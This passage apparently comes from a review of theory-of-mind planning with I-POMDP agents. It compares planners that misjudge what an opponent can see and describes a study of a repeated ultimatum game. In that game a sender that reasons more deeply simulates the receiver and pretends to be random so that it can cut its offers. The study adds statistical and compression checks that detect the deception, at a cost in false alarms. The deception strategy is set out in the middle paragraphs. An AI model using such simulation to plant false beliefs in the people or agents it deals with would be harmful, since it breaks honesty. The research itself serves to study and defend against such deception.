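
Underestimating what the opponent could see turned a win into a heavy loss, while overestimating it did little harm. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the I-POMDP planner ran out of memory when planning more than two steps ahead, while I-POMDP Lite planned ten steps ahead. But I-POMDP Lite still scored 15.2 against the all-seeing opponent when it planned only one step ahead, so the longer lookahead does not explain the loss.

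This suggests that a planner unsure what an opponent can see should assume the opponent sees a lot. The rule is less clearly right for partners, because a driver who assumes that everyone else has seen their car may pull out in front of someone who hasn't.

### Deception by an agent that reasons more deeply

Some forecasts are wrong because another agent deliberately misled the forecaster. An agent that models others only up to a certain depth of reasoning is vulnerable to any agent that reasons more deeply, because the deeper reasoner can simulate it and choose actions that give it false beliefs.

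Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers the receiver a share of 1 unit of money, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver considers two kinds of sender, one that makes random offers and one that wants to keep as much as it can. It should refuse low offers from a self-interested sender to push later offers up, but refusing a random sender's offers is pointless because refusals don't change what that sender offers next.

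A sender that can simulate the receiver pretends to be random. It starts with a fairly high offer, which the self-interested senders the receiver knows about would be unlikely to make. Once the receiver is convinced, the sender cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver accepts them. Bayes' rule does not correct the mistake, because a random sender is exactly as likely to make a run of low offers as any other particular sequence.

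The receiver can still notice that something is wrong without knowing what the sender is doing. Suppose the sender offers 0.5 once and then 0.1 five times, for a total of 1. Six random offers would total 3 on average, and they would total 1 or less only about once in 220 times.

Alon and colleagues build two checks of this kind into an I-POMDP agent. For each type of sender it knows about, the agent simulates 200 sequences of offers and compares them with what it has seen. One check tests whether the agent's total payoff is unusually high or low. The other measures how much gzip, a standard compression program, can shrink the sequence of offers, since a repetitive sequence shrinks more than a random one. The agent permanently rules out any type that fails either check.

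When no types remain, the agent stops best-responding and switches to a fallback policy. In a zero-sum game, the fallback is the strategy with the best worst-case payoff. In the ultimatum game, an agent playing as the receiver refuses every further offer. Refusing costs both players money, but a sender that can simulate the receiver will foresee the refusals and has a reason to avoid triggering them.

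The checks made the deceptive sender vary its offers and share more. In the example Alon and colleagues highlight, the ratio of the sender's total payoff to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent. The sender still pretended to be random, but had to give up more to do so.

A smaller gap between the two does not necessarily leave the receiver better off. Alon and colleagues use the 0.1 per round that the receiver gets when deceived as a baseline. Against a sender willing to keep as little as 10 percent of the money, the best settings roughly doubled the receiver's baseline payoff. Against one that insisted on keeping at least half, most settings left the receiver with less than 0.1, because the refusals started early and both sides lost.

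False alarms are also a serious problem. When the sender was random, the strictest settings almost always made the receiver break off the game by mistake. Even the most lenient settings reduced its average payoff from 0.5 to about 0.4 per round. The agent can't tell whether an alarm comes from deception, an honest mistake or a gap in its own list of types. *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) describes a related danger, in which agents that model others too elaborately start to see hidden motives in innocent behaviour.

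As designed, the payoff check also reacts to offers that are too generous. A sender that shared far more than expected could therefore trigger it, and the receiver would refuse all its later offers. Alon and colleagues note that a designer could make the check respond only to low payoffs, but unexpected generosity can also begin a deception, as it does in this game.
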